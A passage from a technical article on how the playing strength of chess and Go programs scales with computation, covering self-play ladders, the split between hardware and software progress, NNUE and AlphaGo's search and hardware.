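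The top of the Stockfish ladder is its least reliable part, because Hippke played only 100 games for the first halving. Even if 70% of them were draws, the margin of error on the 14-point loss would be nearly 40 points. Still, the losses were small for each of the first four halvings, so Stockfish 8's curve probably did flatten earlier than Houdini's. Lower down, the losses are irregular (175 points for one halving, 86 for the next, then 277) even though Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000. Timing may be part of the reason. On a computer that examines 7.8 million nodes a second, the bottom rung allows about half a millisecond a move, so small delays in starting and stopping the search could matter a great deal. Laskos avoided this problem by limiting nodes instead of time.

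Komodo 5, another strong program of that period, behaved more like Houdini. The forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time* reports that it gained 107 Elo points when its time per move rose from half a second to one second, 93 from one to two seconds, and 81 from two to four.

In Computer Chess Index's ratings, Stockfish 18 led Stockfish 8 by 521 points when each side had 8 seconds for the game, but by only 348 points with 60 seconds. The older program gained 173 points more than the newer one from the same increase in time, or about 60 points more for each doubling. Draws exaggerate this difference because they shrink the rating lead between strong programs. Still, extra time now seems to add very little to the newest Stockfish's strength in ordinary games.

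### Go programs

The programmer Don Dailey organized the most extensive Go study of this kind in the Monte Carlo era, in 2008. MoGo, then one of the best programs, and the much weaker FatMan played on a 9×9 board at many levels, each with twice the playouts of the level below. At level 1, MoGo had 64 playouts a move and FatMan had 1,024, which made them about equally strong. MoGo's rating rose from 688 at level 1 to 2,470 at level 10, an average of 198 points per doubling. *Computer are strong?!*, by topazg, lists results for higher levels, where the rating rose from 2,469 at about 65,000 playouts a move to 2,959 at about 4 million, an average of 82 points per doubling.

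On the full board, the gains from doubling the playouts started higher and fell faster. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) played MoGo against a copy of itself with twice as many playouts in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. The Elo columns show their scores converted with the standard formula.

| Playouts of the weaker side | Stronger side's score, 9×9 | Elo gain, 9×9 | Stronger side's score, 19×19 | Elo gain, 19×19 |
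|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

The Go program Pachi kept improving as its playouts increased, with no sign of a plateau. Baudiš and Gailly (2012), in *PACHI*, tested it on the full board against the open-source program Fuego, which they fixed at 550,000 playouts a move. They raised Pachi's playouts from 15,625 to 8 million and played 5,000 games at each setting. Doubling the playouts added about 100 points in the middle of the range, where the two programs used equal resources, and about 50 at the top. They stopped at 8 million because each game already took more than nine hours.

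DeepMind measured the effect of processors on AlphaGo in 2016, in a tournament among versions of the program with two seconds a move.

| Ordinary processors | Graphics chips | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The second graphics chip added 557 points, and the next two together added 112. The first jump was probably so large because one chip could not evaluate positions as fast as the search supplied them, so the rest of the machine had to wait. From the 8-chip machine to the largest cluster, the hardware grew about 35 to 40 times and the rating rose by 278 points, or a little over 50 points a doubling. This rate understates the value of computation itself, because the table counts hardware rather than playouts, and a program spread over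 many machines loses some of their power to communication. The step from one machine to a cluster added only 47 points, even though the cluster had eight times as many graphics chips and nine times as many processors.

A much smaller experiment suggests that programs with neural networks gained a lot from extra time on ordinary devices. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos had Crazy Stone play at ten seconds a move against itself at five. On a phone, where he estimated its strength at about 3 dan, the version with ten seconds won 58 of 80 games, a gain of 168 points. On a PC ten to twelve times as fast, where he estimated about 6 dan, it won 56 of 80, a gain of 147. With so few games, the first gain could be anything from 90 to 270 points, and the difference between the two gains could easily be chance. By the European federation's formula, the gains equal 0.87 of a rank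 at 3 dan and 0.63 of a rank at 6 dan. The PC's extra speed amounts to about three and a half doublings, and Crazy Stone played about three ranks better on it, which is a similar gain per doubling.

### Why each doubling adds less

The exponential growth of the search tree explains why strength rises with the logarithm of computation instead of in proportion to it. It does not by itself explain why the gain per doubling falls, although a forum member replying to Laskos attributes the fall to it. If every ply multiplies the work by the same factor, doubling the computation adds the same fraction of a ply whether the search is shallow or deep. The gain per doubling can then fall only if an extra ply adds less strength to a deep search than to a shallow one, and the matches with Fritz show directly that it does.

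In chess, draws explain much of the decline in the gain from each doubling. As Fritz searched deeper, the stronger version kept losing about 11% of its games, but more of its wins became draws. In the Houdini experiment, draws rose from 16% of games in the first match to 64% in the twelfth. With draws included, the gain per doubling fell from 303 points to 78. Calculated from wins and losses alone, it fell only from 416 to 247, with most of the decline in the first six doublings. The version with more computation continued to win several times as many games as it lost, but fewer games had a winner. Laskos could not determine whether the ratio of wins to losses keeps falling in longer games or settles at a constant value.

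Draws cannot be the whole explanation, because MoGo's gains on the full board also shrank, and Go is normally played with a half-point in the komi that rules draws out. Bourki and colleagues blame bias in the playouts, the random games MoGo uses to evaluate positions, which running more playouts does not remove. They tested MoGo on a *semeai*, a race between two groups of stones to capture each other. In one position, which they say even a beginner would find easy, Black had already won the race and should have played elsewhere. MoGo did so every time with 1,000 playouts but only 58% of the time with 30,000. The playouts misjudged such races, and adding a separate routine to solve the race did not fix the problem. A network that evaluates positions can remove some of these errors, so this cause of diminishing returns depends more on the software than on the game.

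A program also gains less as it approaches the best possible play, since a perfect player could not improve at all. Jones observed this limit in Hex, on boards small enough for programs to play perfectly. For chess, people have tried to estimate the limit by extending the ladders. Laskos's rule of thumb for Houdini is that a doubling from N nodes a move adds about 18,100/(ln N)² points. Adding up the doublings gives, approximately,

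R = R_max − 26,100 / ln N,

where R is the rating and R_max the rating of perfect play. Under this formula, a program must square its number of nodes to halve its distance from perfection. At a million nodes a move it is about 1,900 points short, and at a trillion still about 950.

These estimates of the limit are not reliable. Laskos fitted a different formula to the same matches and put perfect play at about 4,870 on the CCRL scale. Another forum member added up the gains given by the rule of thumb and got between 4,540 and 4,600. In the thread *Elo Increase per Doubling*, a curve fitted to Komodo's results reached a limit of 6,028, but after more games Dailey, one of Komodo's programmers, estimated 4,210. He treated the exercise as fun because he thought a single number models chess skill imperfectly, since skill is not transitive and has more than one dimension. The ladders show that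 the gains shrink over the range tested, but formulas that fit this range almost equally well give limits that differ by hundreds of points.

### How far the ladders apply

Most ladders rely on games between versions of the same program, which exaggerate the value of computation. Baudiš and Gailly found that going from one processor core to two gained Pachi 380 points in games against itself but only 150 against Fuego. Going from 2 machines to 128 gained it 340 points against itself and 200 against Fuego. A plausible reason is that both versions evaluate positions in the same way, so the one that searches further finds nearly everything the other finds, and more. A different program makes different mistakes and also finds things that Pachi misses.

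Dailey found the same effect in the MoGo study after the Go programmer Rémi Coulom questioned its ratings. In a message that McIntyre (2008) forwarded under the title *Is Rémi correct?*, Dailey reports matches in which MoGo's first ten levels played only GNU Go, an older program that did not use Monte Carlo search. MoGo gained 1,315 rating points over the nine doublings, compared with 1,782 in the main study, where it also played other versions of itself. The comparison is slightly uneven because GNU Go ran at a different setting in the two tests, but Dailey did not think this could explain the whole gap.

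Using self-play results to convert rating points to computing power overstates the importance of hardware relative to software. Suppose a new program is 600 points stronger than an old one in games against a variety of opponents. If a doubling of computation is worth 100 points, as measured in self-play, the improvement is equivalent to 64 times the computation. If the true value against other programs is 74 points, the same proportion as in Dailey's test, the improvement is equivalent to about 280 times the computation.

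Any exaggeration of differences in strength also affects Hippke's estimates of how well Stockfish 8 would have played on old computers. The estimates come from a ladder of twelve matches, each between two versions of Stockfish, so the exaggeration accumulates. Against other opponents, Stockfish 8 with 4,300 nodes a move would probably be rated above 1,903. If so, it would need less computation to reach a given level than the ladder suggests.

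Few ladders include opponents that differ from the program as much as people do. Pachi's ranks on the KGS server, where it played people using two sizes of hardware, provide a rough check. It held a rank of 1 dan with 8 threads on one computer and 3 dan on 64 machines with 22 threads each. It therefore gained two ranks from 176 times as many threads, or about a quarter of a rank for each doubling. The gain was this small partly because Pachi used extra machines much less efficiently than extra cores within one machine, which it used almost perfectly.

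Another limitation is that experimenters have mostly tested the steep lower part of the curve, because thousands of slow games take too long. The highest rung of the Stockfish ladder is 17.5 million nodes a move. According to Hippke, Stockfish 8 examines about 71 million nodes a second on a good desktop processor of 2021. With three minutes a move it would examine nearly 13 billion, more than nine doublings above the top of the ladder. Extrapolating from much faster games, Laskos estimates that Houdini would gain 55 points a doubling at 40 minutes for 40 moves, 45 at two hours, and 25 at a week. The Stockfish results suggest that another program could gain far less.

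Extra computing power that strengthens one program can weaken another. In the messages that McIntyre forwarded, GNU Go seemed to play better at level 8 than at level 10, although a higher level makes it search more. Weston Markham had noticed the same thing in slightly older versions, where level 9 was a little worse than level 8, and level 10 was worse again. Above level 10, the program improved but took much longer to move.

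## Experiments that match old and new programs

Experiments with one program show how much strength extra computation adds, but measuring how much computation better software saves requires matches between programs from different years. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (July 2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a careful experiment of this kind. He wanted evidence on how easily people can improve software, and chess has an unusually long and consistent record.

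Christiano attributed progress in chess to three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. A method may greatly help a program that examines ten million positions a move but do nothing for one that examines 10,000. Programmers adopt such a method once computers are fast enough. A rating list based on games played on modern machines then shows the whole gain as software progress, although the method would have been useless in 1995.

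### Why the direction of the comparison matters

Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its time, and the experimenter cuts the new program's computation until the two play equally well. This measures improvement at the task the old program was written for and excludes gains from adapting software to newer hardware. It may understate what programmers could achieve, because few of them still write software for very slow machines. In the second match, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter gives the old program more computation until it catches up. This measurement also includes the gains from adaptation. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new program might need only 1% of the old hardware's computation to match the old program, while the old program might need 10,000 times the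 modern hardware's computation to match the new one. The compute-equivalent gain would then be 100 in the first match and 10,000 in the second.

The answers differ because the programs' curves of strength against computation are not parallel. John Kominek measured five versions of Stockfish, doubling the nodes each could search per move, and posted the results in 2025 in the forum thread *The future of computer chess*. At its steepest, the curve rose by 100 points per doubling for Stockfish 1.31, an early version, 150 for Stockfish 5, 229 for Stockfish 11 and 319 for Stockfish 16. An old version therefore needs many doublings to gain the strength that a new one can lose in a few halvings. Kominek's ratings also approach a limit, near 4,000 on the CCRL scale, so further doublings may stop helping an old program before it catches up.

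### New programs on old computers

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote chess and Go programs, estimated in June 2009 the slowest computer on which the chess software of the day could play like a grandmaster. He posted the estimate on a mailing list for Go programmers. He rated the chess program Rybka 3 at 3,100 on one 3 GHz core and a grandmaster at 2,500. At 70 points per doubling of speed, the 600-point gap is about eight and a half doublings, which reduces 3 GHz to 8 MHz. He doubled that to 16 MHz because older chips were less efficient, and warned that he might be wrong by a factor of ten.

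A list member named Ian replied with SSDF ratings for Rybka on dedicated chess computers: 2,497 at 203 MHz and 2,634 at 500 MHz. Ian concluded that about 500 MHz was the minimum, though the 203 MHz machine was only three points short of Pascutto's standard. Part of the error in Pascutto's estimate probably came from using 70 points for every doubling. On the lower rungs of the Stockfish 8 ladder, a program loses about three times that many points with each halving, so it drops 600 points in far fewer than eight halvings. The small chips also had slow memory.

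In his first experiment, reported in *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke estimated how much computing power a newer program would need to match the world champion, Kasparov. In 2019, a year before publishing the results, he played Stockfish 8 against slowed versions of itself and against older programs. He then converted the amount of search into MIPS, or millions of processor instructions per second. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486, a home-computer processor introduced in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. By this estimate, a desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

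MIPS give only an indirect measure of how fast a processor runs a chess program. In 2021, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke replaced them with speeds that people had measured by running Stockfish 8 on real machines. These ranged from 1,000 nodes a second on a 386 from 1989 and 6,200 on a Pentium 75 from 1995 to 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999. The new estimate put Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, instead of the 1994 hardware given in the 2020 version. PC programs running on the hardware of their day did not reach that level until about 2006, so Stockfish 8 was about ten years ahead of them. Later posts, including one from April 2024, still link to the 2020 version.

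Judging by Hippke's own numbers, 1997 seems too late. Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 nodes a move to play at 2,850, by interpolation in his ladder. The rating list he calibrated against allows 22.5 seconds a move, so 3,700 nodes a second would be enough. The Pentium 75 was faster than that. His speeds give a date of 1997 only if the program has between one and three seconds a move, far less than a championship game allows.

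A rougher estimate from the Stockfish developers also points to the mid-1990s. In 2020 they estimated that Stockfish 11, on a four-core processor, would be evenly matched with the human champion if the champion had 1,000 times as much time. If the champion takes three minutes a move, Stockfish gets 0.18 seconds, enough to search about 1.4 million nodes at the 7.8 million a second that Hippke assumes for such a processor. To search as many nodes in three minutes, an older computer would need to search 7,800 a second, slightly more than a Pentium 75 could. Neither calculation accounts for the small memories of 1990s computers, and both assume that ratings earned against programs also apply against people.

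Christian Petersen ran a match in 2021, described in the thread *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament*. He slowed Stockfish 13 to the speed of a 45 MHz processor from Motorola's 68000 family, about 300 nodes a second in the middlegame. Its opponent was the Tasc R30, a dedicated chess computer of the 1990s that he rated at 2,350. With 40 minutes for 40 moves, Stockfish won 41 games and drew one. Petersen's rating software calculated its rating as 2,867. The gap can't be measured precisely from a single draw in 42 games, but it is probably at least 400 points. If so, Stockfish 13 played above Pascutto's grandmaster standard at less than a quarter of the clock speed Rybka needed in 2009.

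### Old programs on new computers

Hippke then turned to the other half of Christiano's design in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He first compared two versions of the same program, Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021). Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to play level with Stockfish 13 (uncertainty range 30 to 35). Between those years, the speed of a good processor costing less than $1,000 rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million nodes a second.

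Counting doublings puts the two factors on one scale. A factor of 32 is five doublings, so over eight years the computation needed for a given strength halved every 1.6 years. A factor of 8 is three doublings, so hardware speed doubled every 2.7 years. If S is the gain from software and H the gain from hardware,

software's share = log S / (log S + log H) = 5 / (5 + 3),

or about 62%.

The split between hardware and software varies more when measured in rating points. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the computation. The two versions are 379 points apart on CCRL, where they play many opponents, and 631 apart in the developers' tests of Stockfish against itself. Hardware therefore accounts for 50% of the first gap or 30% of the second, and Hippke credited software with the rest. All his games were played at 30 seconds or less, so slower games might give a different split.

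He also tried the reverse comparison. Stockfish 13 at 375,000 nodes a move played level with Stockfish 3 at 10 million, a factor of 27. The first comparison gave 32, so the direction made little difference over the eight years between the two versions. The two factors agree as well as one could expect, since he played only ten games and Kominek estimates that the work per node has changed by a factor of about two over Stockfish's history.

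Better software made a large difference over 27 years. Hippke matched Stockfish against Rebel 6, a 1994 program that in its day was second only to Chess Genius on the SSDF list, as Lejeune notes in *Retrospect Match*. Rebel lost all of its first 1,000 games, so the gap was very large but could not be measured. Hippke then rented a server and ran 18 games at a time, giving each program one thread, 128 MB of memory, and 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds a move. In 1,911 games Rebel drew 18, all with White, and won none, which puts it 941 Elo points behind Stockfish, give or take 63.

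Hippke took 3,630 as Stockfish 13's rating at this speed, which puts Rebel at 2,689 on the modern server. Rebel's rating on a Pentium 90 was 2,415, so about 200 times the computation raised its rating by 274 points. The total gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server was 1,215 points. Hippke credited hardware with 23% of this progress and software with 77%.

This split is uncertain, partly because the 2,415 comes from the Swedish list of 1996 and the 3,630 from a modern list with different opponents. If the two scales differ by 100 points in either direction, hardware's share could be as low as 16% or as high as 28%. Hippke also gives the search as 17.5 million nodes a move, but his stated speed of 1.5 million nodes a second would produce only about 3 million in 2.1 seconds. Stockfish's true rating at that speed may therefore be lower.

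The order of the two steps matters even more. Hippke gave the old program the new hardware first and credited software with the remaining gain. Running the new software on the old hardware first gives a different split. In another test, he found that Stockfish 13 needed 20,000 nodes a move to match Rebel at 16 million. Rebel searched 90,000 nodes a move on the Pentium 90. If Stockfish 13 searched as many on that machine, and gained 180 points per doubling as Stockfish 8 did in that range, its rating would be nearly 3,100. Software would then account for a little over half of the 1,215 points and hardware for the rest, a split as correct as Hippke's.

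Nobody has made Rebel as strong as a full-speed Stockfish, and it may be impossible. Rebel gained about 36 points for each doubling of computation between the Pentium 90 and the server. At that rate, closing the 941-point gap would take 26 doublings, or nearly 70 million times the computation, and the gain per doubling would probably shrink along the way.

In another match, Fruit 2.1, a strong program of 2005, had 1,000 times as much time as a Stockfish development version of April 2020, on the same hardware, and lost heavily. This version of Stockfish did not yet use a neural network. Ronald de Man, a chess programmer, cites the match in *The future of computer chess* as proof of how far software has come. A thousandfold gain in 15 years would mean that the computing needed for a given strength halved every year and a half. Since Fruit lost even with those odds, the true halving time was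 shorter, at least in games that gave Stockfish almost no time.

Christiano later used graphs from Hippke to compare Fritz, the winner of the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8. He concluded that with modern software, a team could have won that championship while spending about a fiftieth as much on computation as the winner did. With modern hardware, it could have spent far less than a thousandth as much. On a logarithmic scale, software's share of the combined saving is then at most 36%, compared with 62% for the two versions of Stockfish. But Christiano found software far more important for reaching the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs basically could not reach it by running on bigger machines.

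| Programs compared | Years apart | Compute-equivalent gain | Halving time of the computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 8 | 32 | 1.6 years |
| Fruit 2.1 and Stockfish of April 2020 | 15 | more than 1,000 | less than 1.5 years |
| Rebel 6 on modern hardware and Stockfish 13 | 27 | 800 | 2.8 years |
| Fritz on 1995 hardware and Stockfish 8 | about 20 | about 50 | about 3.5 years |

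The gain over Rebel is 16 times the gain over Fritz, although both were commercial programs of the same generation. Some of that difference must come from the programs themselves and from the neural network in Stockfish 13. The rest is what Christiano's third factor predicts, since Rebel ran on modern hardware and Fritz on the hardware of its day, and software progress looks slowest when programs must play well on a 1995 computer.

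### A neural network for ordinary processors

*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) recounts that in late 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which evaluated positions with a large neural network, beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero needed special hardware, and networks like it did badly on small machines. In Hippke's first experiment, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program of the same kind, reached a rating of 3,000 on the equivalent of a 200 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with about half the computation.

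Stockfish's current network, NNUE, came from shogi. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) explains that most leading shogi programs of the time gave a weight to each arrangement of three pieces and added up the weights. After a move, a program only had to subtract the weights of arrangements that had disappeared and add those of new ones. This was fast, but the weights were fixed, so they could not reflect that an arrangement may be useful in one situation and worthless in another. Neural networks can account for this, but those that others had tried in shogi mostly needed a graphics chip and evaluated positions in batches.

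Nasu designed a network that keeps the trick of subtracting and adding. Each input is 1 if a particular piece stands on a particular square while the player's own king stands on another particular square, and 0 otherwise. There are 125,388 inputs, nearly all of them 0. The first layer turns them into 256 numbers for each player:

v = b + W·x,

where x is the list of inputs, W a table of weights with one column per input, and b a list of constants. After a move, the program does not calculate v again. It takes the old v, subtracts the columns of inputs that changed from 1 to 0, and adds the columns of inputs that changed from 0 to 1.

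The chess version has 41,024 inputs, and an ordinary move without a capture changes only two of them, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021). The program therefore subtracts one column of 256 numbers and adds another, once from each player's point of view. King moves require more computation because all of a player's inputs depend on the square of that player's king.

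The remaining layers need a full calculation for every position, so Nasu kept them tiny. They have about 17,000 weights, compared with 32 million in the first layer, and use 8-bit whole numbers, which an ordinary processor can multiply many at a time. Nasu chose the sizes so the program would examine as many positions per second as it had with the older method. The network also evaluates one position at a time without delay, which suits alpha-beta search.

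According to *Stockfish NNUE*, Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote the shogi program YaneuraOu, predicted that NNUE would add about 100 points to Stockfish, and Hisayori Noda built it into Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that when the developers adopted the network in August 2020, it added 93 points in 60,000 fast games and 89 points in 40,000 games with twice the time and eight threads. *Technology Shocks* puts the gain from the whole Stockfish 12 release at roughly 130 points.

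If each doubling of computation adds 73 points, NNUE's gain of 93 to 130 points is equivalent to using 2.4 to 3.4 times as much computation. If a doubling adds 50 points, which may be closer to the truth for programs this strong, the gain is equivalent to using 3.6 to 6 times as much. Either way, NNUE explains only part of the 32-fold gain between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, and the rest must come from many smaller improvements.

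### Stockfish releases in 2025 and 2026

The developers report a gain of up to 20 points for Stockfish 17.1, released in 2025, over Stockfish 17. For Stockfish 18, from January 2026, they report up to 46 points over Stockfish 17, which includes the earlier 20. Stockfish 19, from September 2026, adds up to 44 more and wins over three times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 18 as it loses. (In a pair, the programs play the same opening twice with colors reversed.)

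Much of this progress comes from the network and its training. Stockfish 18 gave the network inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Stockfish 19 also dropped a second, smaller network, which had evaluated some positions incorrectly. The main network's training now accounts for rounding to small whole numbers.

The developers ran these tests themselves, matching each version of Stockfish against its predecessor. In their announcements, "up to" refers to the best result. The announced gains from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 19 total 136 points, while Pohl's list shows a gain of 94 for the same versions.

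The one figure the developers have published for computation is that a user who upgrades from Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 17 can analyze games at least six times as fast at roughly the same quality. That means the computation needed halved about every 1.2 years over the roughly three years between the two versions, slightly faster than between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. The small rating gains since 2021 are consistent with this, because when a doubling of computation adds only 20 or 30 points, even a small gain in rating is equivalent to a large increase in computation. The sixfold figure is the developers' claim about their own program, and they do not explain how they judged the quality of the analysis.

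### Memory, opening books and knowledge computed on modern machines

Christiano asked experimenters to give the new program no more memory than the old machine had, and to leave out opening books and endgame tables if producing them took more computation than the old program's owners could have run. Hippke switched off the books and tables. He left the memory at 128 MB, which he says was possible but uncommon on 486-era machines.

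Endgame tables list the correct result for every position with few pieces. Hippke estimated that the seven-piece tables, which fill 140 terabytes, add about 50 points. That seems high for recent programs, because six-piece tables add only 2.7 points to Stockfish 15, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Hippke also estimated that thinking during the opponent's turn is worth about 30% more time.

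Memory could matter more. Hippke expected the size of the hash table, where a program stores positions it has already examined, to make a difference of only a few points. But *Useful data*, a copy of the Stockfish project's test results, shows a loss of 95 points with a 1 MB table. The network also needs memory. Its first layer in the original chess version fills 21 MB at Nasu's two bytes per weight, which is more than most home computers had in 1994. Petersen's slowed Stockfish used an 8 MB hash table plus the network, so his match imitated an old machine's speed but not its memory.

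A hobbyist has written a new chess program, Phoenix Chess, for the TI-99/4A, an old home computer whose only commercial chess program dates from 1979. Czub reports in *The future of computer chess* that Phoenix Chess consistently beats the 1979 program at its highest level. The new program runs in 32 KB of memory, which limits it to five plies, and it is so slow that games are practical only on an emulator running much faster than the original machine. The hobbyist blames much of the slowness on the programming language.

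Knowledge computed on modern machines is harder to exclude, because it is built into the program. Stockfish's developers train its current network on hundreds of billions of positions, scored by one of Lc0's networks. Christiano used Stockfish 8 in his later comparison because it has no neural network, but the developers had tuned even its handwritten evaluation by playing many test games on volunteers' computers. Kominek describes these machines as in effect a supercomputer cluster, and argues that Stockfish would not exist in its present form if its developers had worked only on phones. He doubts that anyone can fully separate the contributions of hardware and software.

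In the same thread, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington went further and argued that faster computers and larger memories made most of the software progress possible. De Man replied that the Stockfish of April 2020 would have run well on a 2005 computer, and that his own had 2 GB of memory. He agreed that programmers had needed the internet and the ability to test each change in many fast games. De Man makes a convincing case that a 2005 computer could have played that well, but he does not show that programmers in 2005 could have written the program on the computers of the time.

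## The hardware used by professional-level Go programs since 2015

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so nobody outside the company can run it on less hardware or match it against newer programs, as Hippke did with old chess programs. Estimates of its playing compute have to start from DeepMind's publications. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes four versions. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, learned without human games and was stronger still. Between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero, the hardware shrank from a large cluster to a single machine.

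### From a cluster to one machine

The ratings down to AlphaGo Zero come from DeepMind's tournaments. The last two programs did not take part in them.

| Date | Program | Hardware in play | Time per move | Operations per second (estimate) | Rated power | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zen | 8 processors | 5 s | no large network | – | 1,888 |
| 2015 | Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 5 s | no large network | – | 1,929 |
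| Oct 2015 | AlphaGo, one machine | 48 processors, 8 graphics chips | 5 s | 5 to 7 trillion | – | 2,890 |
| Oct 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 1,202 processors, 176 graphics chips | 5 s | 100 to 160 trillion | over 40,000 W | 3,144 |
| Mar 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 5 s | up to 4,400 trillion | about 10,000 W | 3,739 |
| Jan 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 5 s | up to 370 trillion | about 800 W | 4,858 |
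| Oct 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5 s | up to 370 trillion | about 800 W | 5,185 |
| 2018 | ELF OpenGo | 1 graphics chip | 50 s | 27 trillion | – | 20–0 against top-30 professionals |
| 2022 | KataGo | high-end home computer | about 0.2 s (512 positions) | up to 90 trillion | – | about 4,500 on a scale of human ratings |

TPUs (Tensor Processing Units) are chips that Google designed for neural networks. DeepMind (2017) published the power figures for AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee in a chart. They are hardware ratings, not measurements during a game. The 800 W figure for four TPUs is based on the assumption that power is proportional to the number of chips.

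AlphaGo Fan's operations per second can be estimated from the size and speed of its networks. For each of the board's 361 points, a typical layer computes 192 numbers, each from a 3×3 patch of the previous layer's 192 numbers. That takes 361 × 192 × 9 × 192 × 2, or about 240 million, multiplications and additions, so twelve such layers take about 2.8 billion. Silver and colleagues report 3 milliseconds per evaluation in one place and 4.8 in another, so 176 chips could do between 37,000 and 59,000 evaluations a second. This fits their remark that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, which examined 200 million a second.

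The TPU figures are upper limits, because a program rarely keeps all of a TPU's multiply units busy. A TPU has about 65,000 of these units, and at 700 million cycles a second they can do about 92 trillion operations a second.

Some sources give a different figure for the match against Lee Sedol, 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. This matches the largest configuration in DeepMind's hardware tests, which took place before that match. The 2017 paper gives 48 TPUs for the exact version that played Lee, which is more reliable because it comes from the people who built the program. Thompson and colleagues add the two figures together and, counting 16 processors per chip, get about 36,000 "processor-equivalents", or 75 times as many as Deep Blue had. Their total combines two separate machines, and it treats a TPU as equal to 16 ordinary processors, although they note that one TPU has about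 65,000 multiply units.

The reduction from AlphaGo Lee's 48 TPUs to AlphaGo Zero's four is the clearest in the record, because the type of chip stayed the same. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, which implies a lead of at least 600 Elo points. The games used the time controls from the Seoul match, with two hours per player and then three periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master on equal hardware.

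Open-source programs soon reached this level on a single graphics chip. Facebook (2018) announced that ELF OpenGo, its reimplementation of DeepMind's method, had won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 players. The final score was 20–0, according to Meta AI's *ELF OpenGo* page. ELF took 50 seconds a move, and the professionals had unlimited time. ELF examined about 80,000 positions a move, or 1,600 a second, and each position took roughly 17 billion operations.

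*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes how Leela Zero, another open-source program, was trained on graphics chips volunteered by their owners. ELF beat the April 2018 version of Leela Zero by 198 games to 2, but Leela Zero played on its default settings, so the score may exaggerate the difference between the networks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which then overtook both programs.

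### How AlphaGo Zero chooses the next position to examine

AlphaGo Zero examines far fewer positions than a chess program because its network directs the search. Its rule for choosing moves is almost the same as AlphaGo's. In each position s, a playout follows the move a with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a). Q is the move's average evaluation so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and U is the bonus for promising or little-tried moves. In full, the bonus is

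U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

P is again the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of playouts that have gone through it. The sum runs over all legal moves b, and c is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. The program applies the rule in one position after another until it reaches a position it has not evaluated. It then runs the network once to get the move probabilities there and an estimate of who is winning, and uses the estimate to update Q for every move on the path.

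Suppose the program has done 100 playouts, so the square root is 10, and let c be 1.1, the value Wu uses in KataGo. Move A has P = 0.6, N = 80 and Q = 0.10. Its bonus is 1.1 × 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.081, for a total of 0.181. Move B has P = 0.2, N = 20 and Q = 0.08. Its bonus is 1.1 × 0.2 × 10 / 21 = 0.105, for a total of 0.185. The next playout therefore goes through B, although A looks better so far. That playout lowers B's bonus to 0.100, and if B's Q hasn't changed, the following playout goes through A.

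The network gives another move, C, a probability of only 0.001. Its total is 0.011, so the program ignores it. If the averages for A and B stay where they are, C will get its first playout after nearly 10,000 others. If C is the best move, a program with this network needs a very large search to find it. A better network might give C a probability of 0.05, and C would then get its first playout within the first 25 playouts.

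Good move probabilities narrow the search. Three plies with all 250 legal moves at each give about 16 million sequences to examine, but five candidates at each ply give only 125. Good evaluations keep the search shallow, because the program doesn't have to play on to find out who is ahead. In AlphaGo Fan, one evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many games played out by the policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

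DeepMind also measured how much the network's design affected playing strength. It trained four networks on the same games, starting from AlphaGo Lee's design, and gave each the same search and five seconds a move. Using a residual network, a newer type, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more, partly because a merged network needs less computation per position.

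### Brundage's argument that much of the lead was hardware

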